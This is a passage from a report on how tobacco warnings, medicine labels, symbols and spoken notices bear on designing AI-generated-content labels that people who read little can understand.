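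The scorpion symbol presumably meant that tobacco is dangerous, but nothing about a scorpion suggests mouth cancer, so users had to make that connection themselves. Many packets were small and brightly decorated, so someone who missed it might have taken the scorpion for part of the brand's artwork. The words were little help to most users because the early warnings were only in English, as Holdroyd, Puntambekar and colleagues note in *Evaluation of the effectiveness of the Indian government's policies* (2024).

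Gravely and colleagues report that people in earlier Indian surveys and interviews understood the scorpion warning poorly. Hamzah and colleagues cite another Indian study in which people did not understand a symbolic warning and rated it less effective than an X-ray of a diseased lung.

In December 2011, the government replaced the scorpion with four pictures of cancer of the mouth, jaw or neck, beside the words "TOBACCO KILLS". The new pictures were the same size, and manufacturers could choose which one to print. In April 2016, the required size rose to 85 per cent of both the front and the back of the pack.

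Researchers interviewed smokeless tobacco users in four states while each warning design was in use. Gravely and colleagues compared the scorpion with the small cancer pictures among 4,733 people who took part in both of the first two rounds. About 24 per cent of them were illiterate, and 63 per cent had not studied beyond middle school. The change of warning made no significant difference to any measure. Holdroyd and colleagues later added the large pictures to the comparison, which covered more than 5,600 people in each round. The table shows their estimates.

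| Response | Scorpion (2010–11) | Small cancer pictures (2012–13) | Large cancer pictures (2018–19) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew that packets carry warnings | 73% | 73% | 71% |
| Often noticed the warnings | 37% | 32% | 36% |
| Thought about the risks a lot* | 14% | 18% | 34% |
| Felt a lot more likely to quit* | 14% | 19% | 37% |
| Avoided looking at the warnings* | 8% | 10% | 40% |
| Held back from using tobacco at least a couple of times* | 29% | 37% | 35% |

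*Among people who often noticed the warnings.

The scorpion was hard to understand, but around two-thirds of users also did not often notice the warnings, so clearer pictures of cancer did not help them. Users who did notice the warnings showed only small changes, which could have been chance. The surveys did not ask people what either picture meant, so we cannot tell from them whether understanding improved.

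After the large pictures appeared, roughly twice as many people thought about the risks and about quitting, but no more people noticed the warnings or held back from using tobacco. Size may not explain the whole rise, because the last two rounds were about six years apart and there was no comparison group without the new warnings. Holdroyd and colleagues suspect that the pictures had lost their effect through repetition, and that many users rarely saw a legally required warning because they bought loose tobacco or packets that broke the rules.

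Pictures did not remove differences by education either. In the first two rounds, people with low or moderate education were less likely than those with high education to know that packets carried warnings.

Nearly a third of the women used a red tooth powder called lal dantmanjan, compared with a tenth of the men. The law bars tobacco from the powder, so it needs no warning, but some brands contain tobacco anyway. A woman who knew the warnings on other packets could reasonably have taken the powder to be safe because it had none. The surveys did not test whether anyone was falsely reassured in this way.

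### Which findings apply to AI labels

A tobacco warning shows bodily harm that any pack can contribute to, while a label saying a clip was made with AI belongs on only some clips, many of them harmless.

The evidence on fear therefore doesn't apply to process labels. A photograph of a tumour is supposed to disgust smokers, because every smoker would be better off quitting. If an equally alarming picture appeared on every AI-made video, it would put the woman off a ministry's true announcement as well as the fake one. The effect of pictures on intentions to quit (*d* = 0.54) can't be used to predict how an AI icon would affect belief, since the icon should be neither frightening nor disgusting.

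A harm label on a clip that fact-checkers have found to be false is closer to a tobacco warning, because viewers have good reason to reject the clip. A large, alarming picture could be justified on such a label, although it might irritate people who already believe the clip.

The findings on size and position apply to both process labels and harm labels. Most Japanese smokers did not often notice text that covered almost a third of the pack, and a badge in the corner of a video is far smaller. But the Indian surveys suggest that size alone may not be enough. An AI icon would probably attract less attention than a photograph of a tumour in the same space.

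AI icons are more like the scorpion than a photograph of mouth cancer. The photograph shows the harm it warns of, but viewers have to learn what the letters "AI" mean because they don't show a computer making a video.

Smokers have many chances to become familiar with a pack's warning. Noar and colleagues estimate that someone who smokes a pack a day might see the pack 7,300 times a year. Someone watching videos online may see an AI label far less often, and on a different video each time.

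Viewers can misunderstand even a more realistic picture. They recognised the gangrenous foot but attributed it to diabetes, because they didn't know how smoking could damage it. Similarly, the woman might recognise a drawing of a computer beside the minister's face and conclude that he had recorded his speech on one. The drawing would mean little to her unless she already knew that software can fake a speech. There is some hope that a warning could teach her this, since people in the experiment in four Asian countries learned most about the effects of smoking that they hadn't known before.

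AI labels may change beliefs more than tobacco warnings changed smoking, because nicotine is addictive and a smoker can accept everything a warning says and still fail to quit. The woman doesn't have to overcome an addiction to stop believing the minister's video, so she could change her mind much more easily. But designers of AI labels shouldn't treat attention or stated intentions as proof of an effect, because pictures on cigarette packs often changed both without measurably changing smoking.

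The equal gains from picture warnings across education groups may be the hardest tobacco result to repeat with AI labels. Smokers with little schooling already know what a sick body looks like, so a picture of one can work about as well for them as for graduates. Knowledge of AI is much less evenly spread. An icon that makes sense only to people who have heard of AI-made video would help them but not people who haven't, which would widen the gap between the two groups.

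## What do medicine labels show about people who read little?

The tobacco experiments mostly used schooling as a stand-in for reading ability. Researchers who study medicine labels have often tested reading directly and asked people to explain a label in their own words. They also did many of their interviews aloud, so people who read badly could take part. Such people could hardly take part in the online surveys on AI labels.

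### Eight stickers at a Louisiana clinic

American pharmacies put small coloured stickers on pill bottles, with instructions such as "Take with food", often beside a drawing. *Low Literacy Impairs Comprehension of Prescription Drug Warning Labels* (Davis, Wolf and colleagues, 2006) reports a test of eight common stickers with 251 patients at a public hospital clinic in Shreveport, Louisiana. An interviewer asked "what does this label mean to you?" and wrote down the answer. An answer counted as correct only if it covered every part of the message. A second assistant, who did not know the patients' reading levels, rescored the answers, and a panel of five experts settled the doubtful cases.

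Each patient then took a short reading test, the Rapid Estimate of Adult Literacy in Medicine (REALM). Patients read 66 health words aloud, and the number they get right corresponds to an American school grade. Davis and colleagues counted patients as having low literacy if they scored 44 or less, which corresponds to sixth grade (about age 12) or below. The test checks whether people recognise words, not whether they understand them, but its scores correlate closely with those of general reading tests.

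The table shows the share of patients at each reading level who explained each sticker correctly.

| Sticker | Sixth grade or below (74 patients) | Seventh to eighth grade (78) | Ninth grade or above (99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take with food | 78% | 86% | 86% |
| Do not chew or crush, swallow whole | 46% | 85% | 78% |
| Do not drink alcoholic beverages when taking this medication | 42% | 65% | 60% |
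| Medication should be taken with plenty of water | 37% | 73% | 66% |
| For external use only | 8% | 64% | 78% |
| Refrigerate, shake well, discard after (date) | 8% | 18% | 22% |
| Avoid prolonged or excessive exposure to sunlight (shortened) | 4% | 36% | 35% |
| No dairy products, antacids or iron within one hour (shortened) | 0% | 6% | 14% |

Patients in the middle group did about as well as the best readers on most stickers, so scores fell sharply only among patients who read at a sixth-grade level or below. After adjusting for differences such as age and sex, the researchers estimated that patients with low literacy had 3.4 times the odds of a wrong answer compared with the best readers.

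A label can be hard to understand even when its words are short and common. "For external use only" scored at about first-grade level on a formula based on sentence length and word frequency, yet hardly any of the patients with low literacy could explain it. The phrase doesn't mention an action, and few people would say "external use" when they mean rubbing cream on their skin. The label "AI info" is even shorter and has similar faults.

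Strict scoring explains part of the failure on the last three stickers. A patient who said to keep the medicine in the fridge, but did not mention shaking it or throwing it away, got no credit. Most of the best readers also failed to explain these stickers fully.

### Guesses from letters, drawings and colours

In *Misunderstanding of prescription drug warning labels among patients with low literacy*, Wolf, Davis and colleagues (2006) examined the wrong answers from the 74 patients in the lowest literacy group. Interviewers had also asked these patients what the drawings and colours meant.

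Some patients thought the drawing on the "For external use only" sticker meant "radioactive", "chills or shaking" or "take anywhere". One patient evidently relied on the drawing instead of the words and concluded that the medicine would cause dizziness. One person thought the drawing on the "swallow whole" sticker looked like someone who had swallowed a nickel, and another thought it looked like a bladder. The sticker with three instructions showed only a refrigerator, and many people mentioned only the refrigerator in their answers.

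Some patients recognised part of a word and guessed the rest. Several read "external" as "extreme" and took the sticker as a warning to use extreme caution. Others picked out "chew" or "swallow" and reversed the instruction. One answered, "Don't swallow whole or you might choke." Acting on that could be dangerous with a long-acting pill, because crushing it can release too much of the drug at once.

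Colour also misled people. Thirty-one of the 74 patients (42 per cent) thought it showed how serious the message was. They took red to mean danger and yellow to mean caution, and treated blue, green and white stickers as less important advice.

People who read little could make the same kinds of guess about AI labels. A regular TikTok user may recognise the first word of "Creator labeled as AI-generated" and might think the whole line is the name of the person who made the video. A red badge could look like a warning about the content, even if the platform only meant to describe how it was made.

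### Plainer words, then better drawings

Wolf's group later rewrote nine warnings in plain language and tested them on 500 patients in Chicago and Shreveport. Each patient saw either the standard stickers, the plain wording, or the plain wording with a new icon. Patients correctly interpreted 80 per cent of the standard warnings, 91 per cent of the plain ones and 92 per cent of those with icons.

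Across the whole sample, the plain wording produced nearly all of the improvement. But among patients with low literacy, the odds of a correct answer were 3.2 times as high with plain words and the icon as with plain words alone. If, hypothetically, 80 per cent of them answered correctly with plain words alone, adding the icon would raise that to about 93 per cent. The true effect could be much smaller or larger, since the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.4 to 7.5.

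Graphic designers made these icons differently from the confusing ones on the old stickers. They worked with patients to capture the picture each message brought to mind, according to Northwestern University's *Researchers Simplify Prescription Bottle Warnings* (2010).

Few other experiments on wording show what helps poor readers in particular. *The impact of textual elements on the comprehensibility of drug label instructions*, a systematic review, found that most studies did not measure the effect separately for people with limited health literacy, who have difficulty finding, understanding and using health information. Three studies in the review recommended giving instructions in the patient's native language, because patients then measured doses more accurately. The EU's code of practice instead uses the English letters "AI" by default.

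### How many people must understand a picture?

Comparing two icons can show which is better, but not whether either is good enough to use, so standards bodies set pass marks. The best known come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI).

In ISO's *Procedures for the development and testing of public information symbols* (1989), people write down what they think a symbol means, and three judges sort each answer into one of seven categories:

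1. correct understanding is certain
2. correct understanding is likely
3. correct understanding is marginally likely
4. the answer is the opposite of the intended meaning
5. the answer is wrong in some other way
6. "don't know"
7. no answer

The symbol passes if more than 66 per cent of answers fall in the first two categories. Researchers usually give the pass mark as 67 per cent, or two-thirds. ISO's *Graphical symbols* (2014), a later edition, lets the organisation that adopts the symbol set the pass mark. It also allows people who have trouble reading to hear the instructions and answer aloud.

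ANSI's pass mark is stricter. According to the *Symbol Comprehension Testing Protocol* (1991), at least 85 per cent of answers should be correct and no more than 5 per cent should be "critical confusions", which are mistakes that could lead to harm, such as thinking the symbol means its opposite. Suppose 100 people see a drawing for "swallow whole", and 88 explain it correctly, six have no idea what it means and six say it means to chew the pill. The drawing gets enough correct answers but fails because more than 5 per cent of people reversed its meaning.

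Neither threshold has a strong justification. A symbol can meet ISO's threshold even if almost a third of people misunderstand it. That might be acceptable for a sign to a luggage office, but not for a symbol that shows a dose of medicine.

### Local pictures against imported ones

The United States Pharmacopeia, which sets American standards for medicines, has a collection of pictograms for instructions such as "Do not take with meals". Two researchers at Rhodes University in South Africa suspected that many patients in the country would not recognise the objects and symbols in them. They redesigned 23 of the pictograms with help from isiXhosa speakers who had little schooling.

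Dowse and Ehlers, in *Pictograms for conveying medicine instructions*, tested both sets on 304 people from eight South African language groups, none with more than seven years of school. Participants saw all 46 pictures in random order, with no explanation of their meaning. Twelve of the 23 local pictures met ANSI's threshold of 85 per cent correct answers, compared with two of the American ones. The table shows some of the results.

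| Instruction | American version | Local version | Problem with the American picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not store near heat or in sunlight | 10% | 52% | An unfamiliar pill container and an abstract sign for heat |
| Do not drink alcohol with this medicine | 51% | 84% | Glasses that people did not associate with alcohol |
| Do not take with meals | 62% | 87% | An empty plate standing for food |
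| Place drops in the ear | 53% | 95% | An ear on its own, without a head |
| Take four times a day | 80% | 94% | A row of pictures that viewers had to read from left to right |

The American pictures used a single slash to mean "do not", as on road signs. People with very little schooling often ignored the slash or thought it divided the picture in two, and a cross generally worked better. Others read the pictures too literally. Some said they should take tablets when they saw the sun, and they would skip a dose on a cloudy day.

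It is unclear how much schooling mattered. The paper reports that people with no schooling interpreted 18.6 per cent of the pictures correctly, those with one to four years 19.7 per cent, and those with five to seven years 61.7 per cent. But these figures add up to exactly 100 and nearly match each group's share of the sample, so they are probably each group's share of all the correct answers. If so, the groups did about equally well on average, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's other finding that education significantly affected the results for 23 of the 46 pictures.

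In *Design and Evaluation of a New Pharmaceutical Pictogram Sequence*, Mansoor and Dowse (2004) redesigned pictures for a liquid medicine that patients swirl around the mouth and then swallow. The patient in the first version was bald, and people assumed the medicine would make their hair fall out. They mistook two arrows for part of a smile, and many thought they should spit the medicine out. After several rounds of changes, the share who understood rose from 20 of 30 people to 19 of 20.

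The new drawings account for only part of that gain. Everyone in the second group had been to school, but nearly a third of the first group had not. The score for a picture of a refrigerator, which the researchers apparently left unchanged, also rose from 83 per cent in the first group to 100 per cent in the second.

A picture that works in South Africa may also fail with people from elsewhere on the continent. *Comprehension of US Pharmacopeia and South African pictograms by sub-Saharan migrants* (Ferreira-Alfaya, Zarzuelo Romero and Cura, 2024) tested pictograms for ten instructions on 106 people who had recently arrived at a migrant centre in Melilla, Spain. The South African versions again did better than the American ones, but no pictogram in either set was understood by two-thirds of the participants, and many people gave no answer. Results also differed by country of birth. A single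 AI icon for every country would have to work for a much wider range of people.

### Who understands the pictures?

Dowse, Okeyo and colleagues (2023), in *Pharmaceutical indication pictograms for low literacy viewers*, tested ten pictures of symptoms such as coughing and fever, which could show what a medicine is for or what side effects it may have. The participants were 90 isiXhosa-speaking adults in Makhanda, South Africa, with at most 12 years of school. On average, they understood 7.9 of the ten pictures. Eight pictures were understood by at least two-thirds of participants, but only five were understood by at least 85 per cent.

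The designs had been tested and improved over several rounds, and the interviewer began with a practice picture to show people how to work out a meaning from its parts. Even so, the pictures for "general body pain" (51 per cent) and "dizziness" (54 per cent) failed. The dizziness picture had circles and stars above a person's head, a cartoon convention that viewers have to learn. Some people thought it showed a headache, worry or a stroke.

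The researchers also gave a health literacy test designed for South Africans with limited reading skills. The 28 people in the lowest group understood 7.0 pictures on average, the 48 in the middle group 8.1, and the 14 in the highest group 9.0. People with only primary schooling averaged 6.9, compared with 8.5 for those with more. Pictures therefore don't fully make up for low literacy, because the people who most need them tend to understand fewer of them.

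But the association was moderate. Health literacy accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation in scores (a correlation of 0.34), and some people in the lowest group did very well. Health literacy also may not have caused the difference, because participants with better health literacy were usually younger and had more schooling, and the researchers examined each factor separately.

A picture can also pass overall even though many of the people it is meant to help don't understand it. The heartburn picture passed with 71 per cent, but only 15 of the 28 people in the lowest group (54 per cent) understood it. Even this group probably included few people who couldn't read at all, since only eight of the 90 participants said they couldn't read isiXhosa.

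### Explaining a picture aloud

Most of these tests asked people to work out what an unfamiliar picture meant. In a clinic, a nurse or pharmacist can explain the picture, and the patient only has to remember the explanation. Dowse and Ehlers recommend using pictures as reminders of spoken advice, because pictures alone lack detail and people remember little from them.

An earlier experiment suggests that people can remember the explanation. In *The evaluation of pharmaceutical pictograms in a low-literate South African population*, Dowse and Ehlers (2001) showed the same two sets of pictures to 46 isiXhosa speakers with at most seven years of school. They explained every picture at the end of the interview and tested the participants again three weeks later. In the second test, 20 of the 23 local pictures and 11 of the 23 American ones reached 85 per cent comprehension.

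In the larger study, 12 local pictures and two American ones had reached that mark without any explanation. The comparison is rough because the participants were different and everyone who took a second test had heard the explanations. Still, it seems that people can learn even a poorly designed symbol if someone tells them what it means, although 12 of the American pictures fell short even after being explained.

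Pictures also help when they accompany words. *Medicine labels incorporating pictograms* (2005) reports a trial with 87 isiXhosa-speaking outpatients prescribed a short course of antibiotics. Researchers randomly gave 41 of them labels with text only and 46 labels with text and pictograms, then visited them at home three to five days later. Average understanding of the instructions was 70 per cent with text alone and 95 per cent with pictograms. Patients took 72 per cent of their medicine as instructed with text alone and 90 per cent with pictograms. This is stronger evidence than most of the interviews because it measured what people did at home.

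Text, pictures and speech make up for one another's weaknesses. Text can be exact, but some patients cannot read it. Pictures attract attention and are easy to remember, but people may misread them. Speech can correct the misreading, though patients soon forget much of what they hear. Dowse and colleagues cite a 2020 review in which ten of 17 studies found that pictograms combined with written information or spoken advice helped patients keep to their treatment.

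If nobody can design a symbol that people understand unaided, ISO's standard suggests adding text in the users' language or teaching the symbol's meaning through instructions or training.

### A patient with a bottle and a viewer with a phone

Someone who picks up a pill bottle usually wants to get better, so they have a reason to look for instructions. The same sticker is there at every dose. But the woman watching the minister wants to hear what he says about her food ration, and the next clip may have a different label or none.

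The researchers also handed people a sticker or picture and waited for an answer, so they measured how many people understand a symbol after looking at it properly. That is probably more than would understand it while scrolling. They did not measure how many would notice it.

Medicine labels are easier to draw and score than AI labels because most of them are instructions to the patient. ISO's test has an optional second question, "What action should you take in response to this symbol?" The answer is obvious for "Place drops in the ear", but the question has no correct answer for a process label such as "AI info".

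People can still misread an AI label in a dangerous way. If the woman thought the letters meant a computer had checked the video and found it genuine, the label would make her trust the fake more. That would be a critical confusion in ANSI's sense, and much worse than having no idea what the letters meant.

The pharmacist's role may be the hardest part of medicine labeling to reproduce for AI labels. A relative may misunderstand an AI label, and a radio announcer can't tell whether a listener has understood. Wolf and colleagues recommend that pharmacists use the "teach back" technique, in which patients repeat an instruction in their own words. A relative or a community worker could also ask someone to explain an AI label in their own words.

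Pictures can fail even when the subject is familiar. Nearly everyone has been dizzy, yet only about half of the South African participants recognised a picture of dizziness. AI is far less familiar to many new internet users. According to the 1991 protocol, symbols for unfamiliar hazards such as lasers and radiation were unlikely to be understood by 85 per cent of the general public, partly because there may be nothing concrete to draw.

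The closest medical equivalent of a process label may be an icon for the painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol). The icon shows only what is in the product, and whether that matters depends on what else the person has taken. *Testing of Candidate Icons to Identify Acetaminophen-Containing Medicines* describes a test of five designs. People saw the designs alone, on a blurred label and on a readable one.

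In a simulation described in *The Effectiveness of Nonprescription Drug Labels in the United States*, Americans with limited health literacy were more likely to take too much acetaminophen by combining products that contained it. An icon might help them spot the ingredient, but they would also need to know why it matters. Non-prescription medicines containing acetaminophen carry a warning about combining them, and some of the labels in the icon test had a second icon beside that warning. The "AI" label on the minister's video comes with no such advice.

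## Can a picture, icon or sound say "made by AI"?

Medicine pictograms can show things patients have seen before, such as a pill, a glass or the sun. AI labels have no such familiar object to show, because generation happens inside a computer and the finished video looks like any other.

A symbol can get its meaning in three ways. It can resemble the thing it stands for, like the drawing of an ear on a bottle of ear drops. It can suggest the thing by association, as a wine glass on a crate suggests that whatever is inside can break. Or it can be an arbitrary sign whose meaning has to be learned, like the triangle that starts a video. Letters are arbitrary signs too, since the shape of an A doesn't suggest its sound.

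### Pictures of a process nobody can see

A drawing of AI generation would have to show either the tool or the result. Most people would recognise a robot holding a camera, but they might expect a film about robots. There is more to draw in the result. The European Commission's final code of practice (2026) encourages signatories to explain what AI has changed, perhaps with a pictogram showing that it altered a face. A designer could draw one face sliding over another, so the woman would learn something about the minister and not just about software.

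But the code places this detail in a second layer, so she might have to tap the label to see it. The drawing also suits altered footage better than a fully AI-generated scene, which has no original face to show.

A picture that works by association, such as a mask or a puppet on strings, might help many viewers understand that the minister isn't really speaking. But it would also imply trickery, so it would act as a harm label even on a true announcement. A neutral picture avoids that implication but may not suggest anything. These are guesses, since there seem to be no published tests of such pictures as AI labels.

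### The letters, the sparkle and the pin

The marks now in use are all arbitrary signs, or nearly so. The letters "AI" are in the Latin alphabet, so a schoolteacher who reads only Bengali may understand them no better than someone who reads almost nothing. In many typefaces a capital I looks like a small l, so a fluent reader who has never heard of AI might see the name "Al".

According to the legal news site Mondaq, the first draft of the EU's code allowed a temporary icon with "AI", "KI" or "IA", depending on the language, while the final version uses only the English "AI". Fluent German readers would probably have understood "KI" faster, but someone who cannot read has to learn the letters as a shape, and one shape used everywhere is easier to learn than three. The final code also fixes the letters' proportions, which should help for the same reason.

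The sparkle, a small star or diamond, is even harder to interpret. *Labeling Synthetic Content* notes that many platforms put it on buttons that generate something with AI. When the same icon appears on a finished video, it means that the video was made with AI. A newcomer who knows neither use could take it for decoration or a beauty filter. The scorpion on Indian tobacco packets at least suggested danger, whereas a sparkle suggests something pleasant. Smashing Magazine's *New EU Guidelines For AI Labelling* (2026) advises designers to pair any icon with plain text such as "AI-generated".

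The "CR" pin is the logo of Content Credentials and doesn't mean "made by AI". Camera makers and AI companies are both adopting the standard, according to *Signals of Provenance*, so the pin can accompany an untouched photograph or a generated image. Viewers have to open and read the credentials to find out which it is. The woman might reject genuine photographs if a relative told her that "CR" means AI, or trust a fake if he told her it means someone has checked the picture.

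People learn what the triangle on a play button means by tapping it and seeing the video play. They can't learn what the letters "AI" mean by watching a convincing deepfake, because it looks just like a real video.

People might learn what an AI label means by seeing it on impossible scenes. A woman who keeps seeing the letters "AI" on pictures of cats driving buses could work out that they mark invented pictures. She would probably see such labels, since platforms label content that creators openly describe as AI more often than they label deepfakes on sensitive subjects. But she might instead decide that the letters mean comedy, as some British WhatsApp users did with the arrows on forwarded messages.

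### How the EU tested its icons

The EU offers three free icons. The basic one shows only the letters "AI". The second adds "GENERATED", for content made entirely by AI, and the third adds "MODIFIED", for human-made content partly changed with AI. The minister's video would carry the second icon if AI had generated all of it, and the third if someone had used AI to put new words into real footage of him.

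The user tests probably took place in spring 2026. The second draft of the code, which the European Commission (2026) published in March, still presented the icons as early versions that needed testing. The final designs appeared in June. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, had told the drafters that user testing before release was essential.

An annex to the final code describes the tests in one paragraph. Testers compared various designs in "several Member States". They measured whether people noticed, recognised, understood and trusted each icon, and how it affected their view of whether the content was authentic. All the designs scored well on noticeability, but versions with a written word such as "modified" did significantly better on both noticeability and clarity. Participants said the explicit wording left less doubt about what they were looking at.

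The European Commission's *EU Icons for labelling AI-generated content*, a web page for people who want to use the icons, reports that performance improved "across all measures" when the basic icon had a text label. The annex mentions a significant improvement only in noticeability and clarity. Both statements could be true if the gains on the other measures were small, but neither document gives figures.

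They also don't give the number of participants, the countries, the questions or how the testers recruited people. They include no breakdown by age, education or reading ability. According to the code, the Commission will publish the findings and methodology. Until it does, nobody outside the project can tell whether the tests included people with low literacy, or what share of participants could explain an icon correctly. The ISO and ANSI pass marks for symbols are based on that share.

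ALIA's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated or Modified Content*, a notice from Luxembourg's media regulator, reports that the wording "makes it easier for the public to understand". That may be right, but it is unclear from the annex whether the testers asked anyone to say what the icon meant. If they only asked how clear it seemed, people could have rated the label as clear while misunderstanding it.

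### The part that helps is the part she cannot read

Adding a word gave the EU icons their clearest improvement, but the woman cannot use that word. To her, "AI GENERATED" and "AI MODIFIED" are the same two letters followed by different writing. She would not be able to tell from the label whether a speech never took place or was real but had a sentence changed.

A change to a label can raise average understanding and still widen the gap between readers and non-readers. Suppose that 80 of 100 viewers read well and 20 cannot read. With the letters alone, half of the readers and a tenth of the non-readers understand the icon, which makes 42 people. Adding a written word raises the readers' share to 70 per cent and leaves the non-readers' share unchanged, so 58 people understand. A test that reported only the total would show an improvement, even though the gap between the two groups had grown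 from 40 percentage points to 60. These numbers are invented, but the EU results as published could hide the same pattern.

Adding a word to an icon may still help people who cannot read it, because the word makes the icon larger, and size could account for part of the gain in noticeability. If so, the woman might also notice the icon with the word more often and ask about it. Testing it against an equally large icon without a word would separate the effect of size from the effect of meaning, but the Commission has not said whether the testers did this.

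The nephew can also read the label to her, and a specific phrase would tell her more than two letters. Such a phrase can be added to the basic icon. *EU Icons for labelling AI-generated content* gives the example of a deepfake video with the words "voices generated with" in front of the icon. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* notes that custom wording helps where a generic label would not explain which element AI had made. If the phrase is in a language the family speaks, he can read it aloud and she will know that the voice is the part to doubt.

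So the text is worth keeping. On American pill bottles, people with low literacy did best with plain words and a well-made picture together. The EU icons lack the picture, because the letters "AI" don't depict anything.

### Ten designs compared

*Labeling Synthetic Content*, the study that found no effect of AI labels on liking, commenting or sharing, describes its methods in much more detail than the EU has. Its researchers recruited participants through Prolific in August 2024, and 911 passed the checks. Everyone looked at eight pictures laid out like social media posts, four real and four made or altered with AI. One group saw no labels. Each of the other ten groups saw a single label design on all eight pictures.

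The designs drew on four kinds of choice:

- **Tone:** alarming ("Deepfake"), neutral without mentioning AI ("Synthetically generated") or neutral with it ("Made with AI")
- **Colour and symbol:** a red warning sign, a plain diamond or no symbol
- **Position:** covering part of the picture, above it, or on it without hiding anything
- **Detail:** a few words or a fuller account of the content's origin

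Every label design made people more inclined to believe that AI had made or altered a picture. "Made with AI" at the bottom of the picture had the strongest effect, averaging 3.5 on a five-point scale, 0.45 standard deviations above the group without labels. The same words at the top, with diamonds, averaged 3.46. The diamonds apparently added little, but the comparison is imperfect because the label's position also changed.

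The choice among the ten designs explained only about 0.6 per cent of the variation in people's answers. Each design also combined several features, so the results can't show whether red works better than grey, or a diamond better than no symbol. Every design included words, so the experiment also can't show what effect a symbol has on its own, which is what a designer would most want to know when designing for people who cannot read.

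The labels appeared on all eight pictures, including the four real ones, so a higher score on the main measure means that people accepted the label more readily, not that they became better at telling real pictures from generated ones. A design this persuasive would mislead people wherever a platform applied it to a real picture by mistake.

### Trusting a label without understanding it

The researchers also asked people how much they trusted the label. The most trusted design, which scored 3.44 out of five, gave a detailed description of the content's origin in the style of Content Credentials, without mentioning AI. "Made with AI" at the bottom of the picture, the label that most convinced people that AI was involved, scored 3.22.

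The detailed label may have done best partly because of who remained in its group. That group had only 62 people, while each of the others had 81 to 98. The researchers had removed participants who failed a question about the label's content. If the longer text was harder to take in, more people may have failed that question, leaving the more careful readers. Chance or people dropping out could also explain the small group. Either way, a label that works for people who absorbed it could still be a poor choice for people who struggle with text.

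The experiment didn't ask participants to explain what a label meant. The researchers also chose not to record education, because they wanted the views of ordinary social media users whatever their schooling. The study is good evidence on belief and trust among people who can complete a 20-minute written survey, but it provides no evidence on whether people understand the labels.

High trust in a label helps only if people understand the label correctly. Suppose the minister's video carries the "CR" pin and a block of small writing. The woman cannot read the writing, but the label looks official, like the stamp on a ration card, so she takes it for the ministry's seal. She would rate the label five out of five for trust, and it would make her more certain that the minister really spoke.

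The trust scores may mainly reflect how people feel about social media in general, rather than about the labels. People who trusted a label also tended to trust the platform showing it, with a strong correlation of 0.73. A newcomer who doesn't know that the app, the sender and the video's maker are different parties might rate a label by how much she trusts the cousin who sent her the video.

### What blind users can hear

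An audio label would not require any reading. Blind people already get much of their information from phones by listening, and their experience shows how poorly the existing labels work when heard. *Signals of Provenance* interviewed 13 blind or low-vision people and 15 sighted people, who shared their screens while they went through images, videos and audio clips on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram.

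Both groups often overlooked the platforms' own AI labels. They paid more attention to titles, descriptions and comments, which were easier to find and already familiar. The placement of the labels varied by app, and the information attached to them was often unclear. Blind participants had further trouble because parts of the apps did not work well with their assistive tools.

An earlier study that the researchers cite found the same problem with misinformation warnings on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, which were ineffective for 72 per cent of visually impaired users because of poor accessibility and design. So a rule that labels must work with screen readers, like the one in the EU code, doesn't guarantee that visually impaired users will hear them.

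A sighted person who cannot read may have even less to go on. The blind participants could have a title or comment read aloud because they had screen readers and knew how to use them. The woman can't read the title and probably has no screen reader running, so she has to rely on the pictures and the sound. Some participants listened for a flat tone, an odd pitch or missing breaths, but research cited in *Signals of Provenance* found that listeners identified AI speech only slightly better than by guessing, even before 2026's voice generators. Unless the clip comes with a spoken announcement, she probably won't be able to tell from the sound that it is AI-generated.

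### Tones need teaching too

China's standard includes an audio signal, and the EU code requires a spoken disclaimer on sound-only deepfakes. The EU code also permits a third kind of audible label, an "earcon", which is a short sound with a fixed meaning, like the chime that announces a message. The Commission plans to develop an audio-only version of the EU icon.

An earcon, such as two beeps, lets people notice a label without looking at it, but the sound is as arbitrary a sign as the letters "AI". Nothing about it suggests that a computer is imitating a minister. Phones also make many other beeps, which people learn because a message arrives or the battery dies soon afterwards. They can't learn the AI tone this way, because the video just plays after it.

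The code lets signatories use an earcon (a short tone) in place of speech only if they explain it to the public, for example through information campaigns or repeated notices, so that the people who hear it broadly understand it. For the visible icon, the code only encourages signatories to publish an explanation. But someone who has never learned the letters needs that explanation as much as someone who has never heard the tone. Treating the two differently makes sense only if most of the audience already knows what "AI" stands for, which is a fair assumption about many Europeans but not about first-time users.

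### A sentence in her own language

People don't have to learn a symbol to understand a spoken label. Before the minister begins, a voice could say in his language, "A computer made this voice." The woman would not have to notice a corner of the screen, recognise letters or find a menu. She would already be listening, like the Indian villagers who judged fake clips by voice and message.

The wording matters as much as the voice. If "This video is AI-generated" is read aloud, listeners don't have to read it, but they still have to know what "AI-generated" means, and some of the students in Telangana confused AI with Google. Even with the plainer sentence, a listener who doesn't know that software can imitate a particular person might think a computer had improved the recording. "This is not a recording of the minister" would be clearer, but it would be untrue of real footage with one altered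 sentence, so a single announcement can't work for every deepfake.

The language of the clip is a better guide to which language the notice should use than the phone's settings, which a shop assistant or a relative may have chosen. Anyone who can follow the minister can follow a notice in the same language and dialect. The EU code also allows a disclaimer in English, but that would not help this viewer.

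A spoken label has drawbacks that an icon doesn't. At an ordinary pace of about 150 words a minute, a seven-word notice takes nearly three seconds. That is a small part of a two-minute speech but almost a fifth of a 15-second clip, and creators would have good reason to resent it. Deaf viewers and people who watch with the sound off will miss it. A hoaxer can trim the notice from the start of a clip, or add it to a genuine recording to discredit it, and listeners can't tell who is speaking.

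The table sets the options side by side. None of them has published results for people who cannot read.

| Form of label | What the viewer needs | Tests on AI content |
|---|---|---|
| Letters "AI" | To have learned what the shape means | EU icon tests, without published figures |
| Letters with a written word | To read the word, or to have someone who can | Did better than letters alone in the EU tests |
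| Sparkle or diamond | To have learned the sign | Only alongside words, in *Labeling Synthetic Content* |
| Drawing of an altered face | To recognise the drawing and know that software can do this | None known |
| Tone | To have learned what the sound means | None known |
| Spoken sentence in the clip's language | To hear it and know that a computer can imitate a person | None known |

For a video with sound, the spoken sentence seems the best choice for the woman because she would have to learn the least to understand it. This is based on reasoning and on medical research in which patients remembered pictures that a researcher had explained aloud, though a recording can't answer questions as a researcher can.

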